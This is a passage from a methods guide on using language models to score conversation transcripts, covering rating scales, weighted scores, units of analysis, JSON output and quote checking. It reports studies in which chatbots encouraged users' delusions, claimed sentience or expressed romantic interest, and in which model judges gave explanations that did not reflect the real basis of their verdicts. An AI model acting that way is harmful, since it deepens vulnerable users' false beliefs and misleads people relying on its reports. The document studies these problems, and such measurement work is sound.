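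There is also little evidence that the anchors themselves improve a model's scores. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found that describing the points of a nine-point scale didn't consistently improve on a prompt with five scored examples. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the longest prompts, which described every anchor and added more examples, improved agreement on toxicity but not on sentiment. Much of the improvement came from correcting the misunderstanding about the scale from −3 to 3.

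### Clustering on a few values

Models often use only a few of the numbers on a scale. When Licht and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, it gave most of them a 1 or an 8. Human comparisons of the same advertisements implied a quite different distribution. On scales from 0 to 100, models tend to choose multiples of 5 or 10. One likely reason is that round numbers are more common in training text. In one large training dataset, "25 percent" occurs about five million times, and "24 percent" and "26 percent" about one million times each.

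A scale can therefore look more precise than it is. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 scored answers to questions about meetings from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its ratings separated only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. Newer models may make finer distinctions. Ratings could also cluster on a four-point scale, for example if a model gives a 1 to everything it finds unclear. But if 90% of conversations contain none of the construct, most ratings should be 0. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by comparing the model's ratings with human labels.

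One remedy is to use the probability that the model gives to each digit, and not only the digit it produces. A probability-weighted score is the average of all the allowed digits, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{3} k\,p_k}{\sum_{k=0}^{3} p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the score $k$. The denominator corrects for any probability that the model gives to something other than the four digits. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model assigns these probabilities to Maya's conversation and to Priya's:

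| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maya** | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.45 |
| **Priya** | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.80 |

Both would get a 1, but the weighted scores show that the model came close to giving Maya a 2. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that choosing the most likely score can give the same result for quite different sets of probabilities.

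Weighting the scores usually helps. On three sets of political texts, Licht and colleagues got better measurements from weighted scores than from the model's direct answers or from asking it which of two texts showed more of the construct. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the average consistently beat the most likely score, and Liu and colleagues found the same in most of their usable comparisons. Weighting may also reduce the need for a finer scale. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a weighted five-point scale did about as well as a seven-point one (0.263 against 0.254 on a health benchmark).

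Weighting helps less when the model is very confident in its answer. Licht and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama was much more confident than the 8-billion-parameter one, so its weighted scores stayed closer to the original clusters. Asking for reasoning before the score has a similar effect, because the reasoning often makes one digit far more likely than the others. Maya's prompt asks for reasoning first, so its weighted scores would probably differ little from whole numbers. A researcher could run a second version without the rationale to get more informative probabilities, but that version would give no explanation before the score.

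Some providers don't give users access to the probabilities, but a researcher can approximate the result by running the prompt many times and averaging the scores. The calculation is simplest when every score is a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. Some models split 10 into two tokens, so Licht and colleagues ended their scale at 9. A scale from 0 to 3 also avoids this problem.

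A weighted score such as 1.45 also matches no anchor description, and calculating it treats the steps between levels as equal. The score can hide the reason for the model's uncertainty too. A conversation gets a 1.5 whether the probability is split evenly between 1 and 2 or between 0 and 3. The first split reflects uncertainty between neighbouring levels, but the second may reflect uncertainty between two definitions of the construct. Researchers who save all four probabilities with each score can find conversations with the second kind of split and read them.

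## How much transcript and how many constructs per call

Maya's prompt asks for one score for the whole conversation. A researcher could instead have the model score each of her four messages, or a few turns at a time. The stretch of text that gets a score is called the unit of analysis. It can be smaller than the text the model reads, because a message often makes sense only after the turns before it. Turn 7, where Maya writes "You know better than I do how these should sound. You pick", shows what each choice reveals:

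| Unit scored | What the model reads | What it can tell |
|---|---|---|
| One message | Turn 7 | Maya defers, but "these" could refer to anything |
| One message with context | Turn 7, after turn 6 | She is leaving the tone of an email to the assistant |
| A window | Turns 5 to 8 | She also insists on her own start date |
| The whole conversation | Turns 1 to 8 | She came to discuss a job offer, so the tone is a minor matter |

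A prompt that includes context has to identify the message to score, or the model may score the context as well. Dividing a transcript into windows can separate a question from its answer. Overlapping windows avoid this but can count the same remark twice.

The right amount of transcript per call depends on the construct. If a client describes a panic attack and the counsellor replies "Everyone gets nervous", those two messages are enough to show that the reply is dismissive. The bond between client and counsellor develops over many exchanges, so one warm reply is weak evidence of it. For a stable trait, even a whole conversation may be too little, which is presumably why Matšenas and colleagues scored personality from 20 conversations at once.

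### Mean, maximum and count

If the model scores single turns but the researcher wants a score for the conversation, a rule has to combine them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model rates how dismissive a counsellor is in each of ten replies, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (severely):

| Session | Scores for the ten replies | Mean | Maximum | Replies scored 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 3 | 0.3 | **3** | 1 |
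| B | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | **0.8** | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 2 0 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 | 0.4 | 2 | **2** |

The worst session depends on the rule. Session B has the highest mean because the counsellor is slightly dismissive nearly all the time. Session A has the highest maximum because of a single severe remark, and session C has the highest count because clearly dismissive replies occur most often there. A supervisor looking for remarks that might drive a client away would want the maximum, as in Pulipaka and colleagues' sycophancy ratings. The mean suits a study of a counsellor's usual manner.

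The maximum is also the most sensitive to errors. If a model wrongly gives a 3 to 1% of harmless replies, and the errors are independent, about 10% of harmless sessions with ten replies will get a maximum of 3, compared with 53% of those with 75 replies. Long sessions would look worse than short ones even if the counsellors behaved identically. A count also grows with length unless the researcher divides it by the number of replies. A mean can hide one serious remark by averaging it with 74 ordinary ones.

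### Turns and sessions in psychotherapy

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of 1,610 one-to-one therapy sessions with 37 clients. Models scored the therapist's empathy and the client's emotions and self-disclosure turn by turn, but scored rapport, the bond between therapist and client, over longer stretches. The main analysis related each session to the rapport in the previous one, so it excluded each client's first session and used the remaining 1,573.

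To check the scores, 27 trained students who had studied some psychology rated samples of the same material:

| Construct | Unit scored | Context | Sample and raters | ICC(2,k) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (three kinds) | Therapist's turn | 2 earlier client turns | 50 turns, 3 raters | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| Reflection | Therapist's turn | 2 earlier client turns | 50 turns, 3 raters | 0.66 | 0.75 |
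| Self-disclosure | Client's turn | 2 earlier turns | 150 turns, 3 raters | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Nine emotions | Client's turn | 5 earlier turns | 450 turns, 6 raters | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Rapport | Segment of a session | None | 200 segments, 6 raters | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The preprint *Empirical Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) reported a mean correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. The journal version (November 2026) omits that figure, but the 15 correlations it lists still average 0.66. Between the two versions, the team replaced GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3.5 Flash to rate emotions. This raised the mean ICC for emotions from 0.61 to 0.74, but the mean correlation only from 0.63 to 0.64. The new model's scores were therefore closer to the human ratings in level and spread, but it ranked the turns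 hardly any better.

ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of averaged ratings, so it overstates the reliability of a single score. If the two raters being averaged are the model and the human mean, then 0.81 for rapport corresponds to about 0.68 for one of them, the same as the correlation. The emotion sample may also have been easier to rate than the full dataset because, according to the preprint, it was drawn from passages already rated as highly emotional. Such a sample contains few of the quiet turns where a model could miss an emotion altogether.

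The result for rapport applies only to segments, not to whole sessions. The preprint defines a segment as a tenth of a session, or about 15 turns on average. The students found rapport hard to judge from so little dialogue. The average of six raters had an ICC of 0.72, which implies about 0.30 for a single rater. The prompt reached a correlation of 0.76 on 51 full sessions from the online support service 7 Cups, but the team had used those sessions to refine the prompt.

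The rapport scale also works badly for short segments. It runs from 1, "very strong evidence against", to 7, "very strong evidence", and 4 means no evidence. Fifteen turns about a client's shift pattern might deserve a 4 even in an excellent relationship, so averaging ten segments would pull a session's score towards the middle.

The choice of unit may have affected the study's findings. Chen and colleagues found that more empathy in a therapist's turn was associated with slightly more disclosure in the client's next turn (a standardised coefficient of 0.086), but rapport in the previous session was not associated with disclosure (−0.003). They suggest measuring rapport over a longer period, and note that an observer's view of the bond is not closely related to the client's own.

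### Smaller pieces of a classroom discussion

Unlike the psychotherapy study, *Analyzing Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment* (Tran, Pierce and colleagues, 2024) compared units for the same construct. It used 112 transcripts of English lessons from fourth- and fifth-grade classes in Texas, and human raters had scored each lesson from 1 to 4. On whether the teacher links students' contributions, for example, a 1 means never, a 2 once (or only by restating them), a 3 twice and a 4 at least three times. The scale is nearly a count that stops at three, so the rule for combining turns is part of the rubric.

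Mistral and Vicuna, two open models with seven billion parameters each, scored two teacher behaviours and two student behaviours. The researchers varied the task, the amount of text per call and the number of examples. They asked the models to give a score from 1 to 4 directly, count the relevant moments, extract the relevant turns, or answer yes or no for each turn. A program converted the other three kinds of answer into scores. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores, averaged over the four behaviours, and Mistral's running time for one lesson.

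| Task | Text per call | Examples | Mistral | Vicuna | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score directly | Whole lesson | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 11 |
| Count | Whole lesson | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Count | 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 11 |
| Count | 1,000 tokens | 10 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 12 |
| Extract turns | Whole lesson | 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 17 |
| Extract turns | 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 25 |
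| Extract turns | 1,000 tokens | 10 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 27 |
| Yes or no per turn | 5 turns | 0 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 223 |
| Yes or no per turn | 5 turns | 10 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 233 |

Scoring the whole lesson directly worked worst. Shorter excerpts alone raised kappa by 0.04 at most, while adding ten examples raised it by 0.11 to 0.13 when the task was to extract or classify turns. Small units helped partly because they left room for examples; ten complete lessons would not have fitted into the prompt. The examples made almost no difference when they showed only a count, perhaps because the model couldn't tell from a count which turns had been included. *Improving In-context Learning Example Retrieval for Classroom Discussion Assessment* (Tran, Litman and colleagues, 2025) later proposed a way to select better examples and control their mix of labels.

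These gains may not carry over to a bond or to psychological safety, which can't be scored by counting separate moments. Both models are also small and old, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with complete transcripts when it rated veterans' transition stress. But where a rubric counts events, having the model find them and a program count them is sensible, and it also produces a list of turns that a person can check.

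Better agreement with the human scores didn't always lead to the same conclusions. The lessons came from a randomised trial of coaching for teachers, and the human scores showed that coaching improved both the students' use of evidence and the overall quality of discussion. *Multi-Dimensional Performance Analysis of Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment*, the extended journal version, repeated this analysis with scores from the four best combinations of model and prompt. Only one of the four, Mistral giving yes-or-no answers with ten examples, reproduced both effects. An older trained classifier also reproduced them, although its average kappa (0.65) was within the range of the other three combinations (0.64 to 0.67).

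### When one score colours the next

A model can also rate several constructs in a single call, such as empathy, trust and psychological safety. Human raters who score several constructs together are prone to the halo effect, in which one judgement about a person influences the others. For instance, a teacher who finds a pupil likeable may rate the pupil's work too highly.

A model could show a halo effect for two reasons. It may base all its scores on one global impression of the conversation, as Lin suspects of the depression ratings. Each score can also affect the next, just as a rationale affects the score that follows it. For example, a high score for psychological safety may be more likely after "empathy: 3" and a rationale about warmth than in a fresh call. Rating each construct in a separate call removes the influence of earlier answers, but the transcript can still create the same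 global impression each time.

Related constructs often occur together, and human experts' ratings of empathy sub-scales overlap too, so high correlations between scores aren't enough to show a halo effect. The psychotherapy study offers a rough check. One prompt asked for three kinds of empathy together: emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations (questions that invite the client to say more). Another asked whether the therapist had reflected the client's words back. If the scores had depended mainly on which constructs were rated in the same call, the three kinds of empathy should have clustered together. Instead, explorations formed their own group, and reflection clustered with emotional reactions and interpretations.

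In the same data, clients' self-disclosure correlated at 0.58 with sadness, fear, anxiety and depression, even though different models had scored disclosure and emotion in separate calls. The prompt counts revealing "emotional experiences" as high disclosure, so the overlap may come from the definitions, which separate calls can't fix.

### Joint and separate questions compared

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares judging a text on the whole rubric in one call with making a separate call for each criterion. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged each text once each way. The nine sets of texts came from public benchmarks and included single chatbot replies, whole dialogues, essays and answers to questions.

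Accuracy against the human labels mostly stayed about the same. Of the 27 comparisons (three models on nine sets), two showed significantly higher accuracy with the whole rubric and two showed significantly lower accuracy. In 16 others the difference was reliably under five percentage points, and seven were inconclusive. None of the 12 comparisons on dialogue showed a significant difference, although the set of whole dialogues had only 25 conversations. The joint runs took place eight days after the separate ones, so a model update could have affected the results.

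Both improvements were on essays by English learners, where Luna gained 5.9 points and Gemini 6.1. Luna's accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. That could happen if scoring the traits together pulled their scores towards a common level, though the study didn't test this. Accuracy is a poor way to detect halo effects, because a joint call could make the errors on different criteria more alike without making them more frequent.

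Carry-over can also improve a rating. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had models rate short texts rather than dialogue. Each text explained why a rule system had denied someone's request, such as an application for public housing. The joint prompt asked, in order, whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. A program could use the rules to compute the correct answer to the approval question.

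The study measured how well each rating separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that couldn't. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen explanation of the useful kind gets a higher rating than one of the other kind, with 0.5 for chance. GPT-6 Luna rated 700 explanations both ways:

| Rating | All questions in one call | One question per call |
|---|---|---|
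| Would acting on it work? | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Overall quality | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Results for the approval question hardly changed, but the quality rating was more accurate when it came right after that question. Presumably, the model's answer about whether the advice would succeed then had more influence on its quality rating.

The carry-over from the earlier question improved the measure if a good explanation is one that gets people approved, but contaminated it if "quality" means clear writing. Likewise, putting a question about deference before one about trust in the prompt for Maya's conversation could make the trust rating follow the deference rating more closely. That would be a serious flaw in a study of whether people who trust an assistant also defer to it, because the prompt could produce the correlation.

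### The price of separate calls

Separate calls cost less than their number suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests to judge one criterion at a time, but paid 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost was for the text the models generated, including their reasoning, and they had to generate much of that text for each criterion whether they judged it separately or with others.

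But their longest dialogue or essay had 1,114 words, and a therapy session can be many times longer. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 tokens, each of seven constructs needs 500 tokens of instructions and 300 tokens of output, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Rating all seven constructs in one call costs as much as 24,000 input tokens, while seven separate calls cost as much as 84,000, or 3.5 times as much.

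Many providers offer prompt caching, which means they charge less for text at the start of a prompt if they have recently processed it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price and the transcript comes before the construct's definition, the seven calls cost as much as 30,000 tokens at full price, or 1.25 times the price of the joint call. The saving depends on this order. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion first, so the models had to process nearly all of each text again at full price.

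A failed request loses more judgements when the call rates several constructs jointly. Five failed requests to DeepSeek in the joint runs lost 24 judgements, while nine failed requests in the separate runs lost nine.

Separate calls are worth the extra cost when the research question is how two constructs are related. Chen and colleagues used them for empathy and self-disclosure, although they rated all nine emotions in one call. A joint call is probably good enough for items that the researcher will average into one score. Researchers can test this in a pilot by rating the same transcripts with separate calls, with a joint call, and with a joint call that reverses the order of the questions. If the correlation between two constructs changes noticeably with the order, the joint scores are unsafe for studying how those constructs are related.

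## JSON output and supporting quotes

Whether a study rates seven constructs in one call or in seven, a program has to read the answers, because nobody will copy thousands of scores out of paragraphs by hand. Most rubric prompts therefore ask for JSON, a text format that gives every value a name, such as "score". A schema is a description of which names must appear and what kind of value each one takes. This schema fits the answer that Maya's prompt asks for:

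```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "rationale": {"type": "string"},
    "quotes": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "turn": {"type": "integer"},
          "text": {"type": "string"}
        },
        "required": ["turn", "text"]
      }
    },
    "score": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 3}
  },
  "required": ["rationale", "quotes", "score"]
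}
```

A string is a piece of text and an array is a list. With this schema, a program can reject a score of 4, a score of "slight" or an answer with no list of quotes, but not a quote that Maya never wrote, because any text counts as a string.

### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

The simplest way to get JSON is to ask for it in the prompt. This guarantees nothing, because the model can still return text that doesn't parse. The alternative is constrained generation, in which a program blocks every token that would break the schema while the model is writing. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe the usual method. At each step the program sets the probability of invalid tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

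$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,v(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,v(x')}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's own probability for the next token $x$, and $v(x)$ is 1 if the schema allows that token and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model has reached the score in Maya's record:

| Next token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Quotation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the constraint** | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
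| **With the constraint** | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |

The quotation mark would have opened a word such as "slight". Blocking it multiplies the probability of every digit by 1.25, whether the score is right or wrong. If the right score is 2, the model is still more likely to give a 1 than a 2.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Constrained Decoding*. If the prompt, the format and any preceding reasoning stay the same, a constraint that allows the correct answer can't make it less likely. In ratings, however, the constraint can rule out the correct answer. If a transcript gives no basis for judging, the correct answer is null, but a schema that allows only 0 to 3 forces the model to produce a number. The schema may also force a number from a model that would otherwise have declined to rate a disturbing message.

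Constrained generation guarantees that a finished answer fits the schema, but the model can still hit its length limit before the closing brace. Lee and colleagues found that constraining the output also doesn't make answers more accurate on average. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the more worrying failure "wrong answer, valid schema". A broken record is easy to notice, but a wrong score in a well-formed record enters the analysis undetected.

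### Dropping the failures

Researchers who ask for JSON but don't enforce it will get some answers that a program can't read. Leaving these answers out is easiest, but it biases the results if failures are more common in conversations that show the construct.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations show strong attachment to a chatbot. The model returns broken JSON for 2% of the ordinary conversations but 20% of those with strong attachment, because the text it copies from them contains more quotation marks and line breaks. Dropping the failures leaves 882 ordinary conversations and 80 with strong attachment, so the study would report a rate of 8.3% instead of 10%. Refusals could have the same effect, because a model is more likely to decline to rate a message about self-harm than one about a spreadsheet.

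Recording the failures as missing makes the problem visible. In the example, the rate of strong attachment would be between 8.0%, if none of the 38 failures showed it, and 11.8%, if all did, so the researcher can report that range. Retrying failed requests narrows the range. Comparing the failures with the rest by length, topic and source also helps, since a cluster of failures in one group of users would be a warning even if the total were small.

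### Does the format make the answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to write their reasoning inside JSON. The company dottxt, which develops constrained-generation software, replied that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained conditions differed in more than the constraint. Later experiments try to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it.

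Lee and colleagues tested ten models on maths, science and logic problems. For the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points. Some losses were much larger. Qwen3 8B solved 84% of a set of competition maths problems when it answered freely, about 75% when the prompt asked for JSON, and about 68% when a constraint also enforced it. Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and on average did slightly better.

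In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained answers using the same prompt and required format, and found that the constrained answers were at least as accurate. In one puzzle, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. With the same written reasoning, Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.9%. Some of the gain arose because the study counted a correct answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it. Limiting a score to the whole numbers from 0 to 3 is a similar restriction.

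The newest test had the opposite result. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) found that asking for JSON lowered accuracy little or not at all on 200 school maths problems, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models' built-in reasoning was off. Nguyen and colleagues used problems from the same collection, so the choice of problems probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The two studies enforced the format with different software, which may partly explain it.

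Most of these results come from problems with a definite answer, and a maths problem needs a chain of exact steps that a rating of empathy doesn't. Lee and colleagues also tested open-ended writing, where asking for LaTeX, a typesetting format, lowered the quality scores of five models by about 5 to 16 points out of 100. Writing an essay also differs from rating a conversation, so the losses for ratings may be smaller or take another form, such as a shift towards the middle of the scale. A researcher can find out by rating the same labelled transcripts with and without the format constraint. If the constraint makes the ratings worse, the model can write its assessment freely and a second call can convert it to JSON, which recovered most of the lost accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests. The second call can introduce copying errors, so a program should check the quotes after the conversion.

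### Nineteen sets of chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used JSON records with quotes on a large scale. They studied "delusional spirals", long exchanges in which a person's false beliefs grow, often with a chatbot's encouragement. Nineteen people who had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots, or their families, shared logs containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

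The team read samples of the logs and drafted 53 codes, then reduced them to 28 over several rounds of comparing their labels with a model's. Eighteen codes, such as claiming to be sentient, apply to the chatbot's messages, and ten, such as expressing romantic interest, apply to the user's. Each code has a description, exclusions and up to 12 positive and negative examples.

Gemini 3 Flash then rated every message for one code at a time. If users and chatbots wrote equally many messages, that comes to about 5.5 million ratings. For each rating, the model read the target message and the three messages before it, which the prompt allowed it to use only to clear up ambiguities. It returned three fields in this order:

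| Field | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the message does or doesn't match the code |
| Quotes | Exact, unbroken quotes from the target message, as short as possible but understandable on their own; an empty list if nothing matches |
| Score | 0 for clearly absent, 5 for borderline, 10 for strongly and unambiguously present |

The researchers counted a message as a match if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others. They treated the score as a rough measure of the model's confidence, but they prompted the model to rate how strongly the message shows the condition. A message can show affection weakly but clearly, as in "I'm a little fond of you", or strongly but ambiguously, as in a passionate love poem that may be part of a role-play. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the expression was weak or the model was unsure.

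Format errors affected 120 messages (0.03%), which is far too few to matter for common codes but could matter for rare ones. For example, the team confirmed suicidal thoughts in only 69 messages across all the logs.

To check the model's labels, the researchers drew 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had marked as matches and ten at random. Three raters from a pool of seven team members labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. The table shows agreement among the human raters as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, and agreement between the model and the human majority as Cohen's kappa.

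| Sample | Messages | Kappa among humans | Kappa, model and majority | Model's matches that the majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the model | 280 | 0.444 | 0.264 | 164 of 250 |
| Random | 280 | 0.555 | 0.448 | 19 of 49 |
| Both together | 560 | 0.613 | 0.566 | 183 of 299 |

(In the first row, 30 of the messages no longer counted as matches in the final comparison.)

The model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, and the gap was wider within each half of the sample than in the two halves combined, where the figures were close (0.566 versus 0.613). Both combined figures are higher than those for either half because one half consists mostly of matches and the other mostly of non-matches, which gives the raters a large, easy difference to agree on.

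The random half better represents the logs as a whole. In it, the model marked 49 messages, about twice as many as the human majority, which marked 25. Moore and colleagues' estimates of how common each behaviour was, such as delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages, could well be too high as a result, though the error surely differs between codes. For the two most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message that the model had marked. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, and used only the confirmed messages in their analysis.

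### Rationale first or score first

Moore and colleagues switched off Gemini's built-in reasoning, so the rationale field was the only place the model could write about a message before scoring it. As in Maya's prompt, the rationale has to come before the score to influence it. The order of the fields probably matters less with built-in reasoning on, because the model writes out its reasoning before it begins the record.

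A prompt can accidentally ask for the score before the rationale. *BoRP* (2026) includes a dialogue-scoring prompt that tells the model to formulate a rationale and then base a score on it, but requires the score to come first in the output. A model without built-in reasoning therefore can't write out the rationale until it has already given the score.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, measured how much the order changes the scores. They collected 25 sets of dialogues written by language models, each with problems such as repetition or contradictions, and had four GPT models rate them from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The table gives the mean scores for three of the models.

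| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

For the older GPT-4, putting the reasons before the score raised the mean score by about two points, probably because the model listed the faults it had found and then gave a score that fitted the list. The order made little difference for GPT-4 Turbo, but its mean was almost a point higher when the prompt asked for reasons, even if they came after the score. Reasons written after the score can't have influenced it, but the request for them could have, because it was in the prompt from the start. Chen and colleagues didn't collect human ratings, so their results show that the order matters for some models but not which order is more accurate.

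The studies that do have a reference disagree on whether the reasoning should come before the score. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), writing the analysis first gave better results on 85% of the measures, and scores that came first sometimes contradicted the reasons after them. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model rated short machine-written continuations of text from 0 to 2. Its ratings agreed better with human annotators when it was asked for the score first, which also cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10. Anglin and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer slightly lowered F1, which also counts against a general rule of putting the reasoning first.

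*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared all three arrangements. Two small judges, Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-OSS 20B, decided whether answers to medical and science questions met given criteria. Two models had written the answers, which made eight combinations of judge, writer and subject. Accuracy was measured against the majority vote of three larger models, not against human ratings. Putting the verdict first was the most accurate arrangement in five of the eight combinations. It also made the judges more lenient, so they recognised more of the criteria an answer met but also accepted more of those it didn't meet. Leaving out the explanation gave the most repeatable verdicts.

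Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. That fits the mixed results, since a rationale can help only if it is better than the model's first impression. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that deeper reasoning made judges' comparisons of answers only slightly more consistent.

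In a rating study, it is safest to treat the order of rationale and score as part of the measuring instrument. Scores from rationale-first prompts shouldn't go into the same analysis as scores from score-first prompts. A researcher with labelled conversations can test both orders, and if nobody will read the rationales, a prompt that asks only for the score is a reasonable third option to test.

### Checking that a quote exists

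A prompt can demand exact quotes, but only a check against the transcript shows whether the model supplied them. The steps are the same as for Maya's record: normalise the text (ignore differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation style), search for the quote, confirm the turn and speaker, and retry once if anything fails. Each step has a detail that is easy to get wrong:

1. When normalising, leave apostrophes inside words alone, or "I'll" and "ill" will become the same.
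2. Reject empty quotes before searching, because a computer finds an empty string in every message. Save the position, so that a reader can see the surrounding words.
3. If the quote occurs only in one of the context messages, record "wrong turn" and not "invented".
4. Name the faulty quote in the retry. If the second answer fails too, flag the record for a person and keep both answers, because the score may have changed between them.

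Some programs accept quotes that only approximately match the source, which keeps many records with harmless copying errors. But "I do trust you" differs from "I don't trust you" by only three characters, so a similarity threshold can accept a quote with the opposite meaning. Having a person check near matches is safer.

Constrained generation could in principle make the string search unnecessary by allowing only exact, continuous excerpts from the message in the quote field, so the model could not invent a quote. However, an invented quote is a useful warning that the model found no real evidence. A constrained model that found no evidence might instead copy irrelevant words from the message, which a string search would not detect.

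The speaker label can also be misleading about who wrote the words. One of the 19 users asked the chatbot to write a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into several conversations. A program checking quotes would find the words in the user's turn and accept them, although the chatbot had written them.

### Does the quote support the score?

A quote can be exact, unbroken and from the right speaker but still be poor evidence. For example, if a user writes "I never said you know better than me", the model might quote "you know better than me" as a sign of deference. Moore and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring quotes to be minimal but self-contained. These requirements can conflict, because a model that shortens a quote may remove a word that reverses its meaning.

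Context can also disqualify a quote. Their codebook excludes anything the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else. If a user asks for help with a letter to their wife and the chatbot writes "I think about you every day", the quote isn't evidence of the chatbot's romantic interest in the user, though a reader who saw only the quote would probably accept it.

So someone has to read the quote alongside the definition and the surrounding turns, though a second model can do a first pass. Zhang and colleagues had a larger model judge whether each explanation supported its verdict. In seven of the eight combinations, it found support more often when the explanation came after the verdict. This is the opposite of what the 2024 dialogue study found, but it isn't surprising, because a model that has already given a verdict can write an explanation to match. A good match therefore doesn't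 show that the verdict is right. For quotes, a more demanding test is to hide the score from the second model and ask it whether the quoted words meet the definition.

Quotes also make false positives easier to find than missed cases. A reader can quickly check the quotes behind 299 matches and discard the bad ones, but a message that the model wrongly scored 0 has an empty list. In Moore and colleagues' random sample, the model missed six of the 25 messages that the human majority had marked. Finding such errors requires reading a sample of the messages scored 0.

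### Did the quote cause the score?

Even if a quote is real and fits the definition, the model may have based its score on something else. It might have rated a user's dependence as high because the conversation was long, and then found a remark to quote. Psychologists call it rationalisation when people reach a judgement for one reason and sincerely give another.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for rationalisation in five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. In most of their tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was better. Changing only the labels, the researchers first gave the judge false information about whether a language model or an older program had written each summary, then revealed the truth. Judges that gave a direct verdict with a short explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases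 after seeing the true labels.

The labels also affected explanations when the verdict didn't change. About 43% of these explanations from Mistral 7B used language that matched the label, compared with 25% to 35% from Llama 3.1 8B and at most about 10% from the other three models. A reader of the affected explanations would have learned what the label suggested rather than why the judge reached its verdict.

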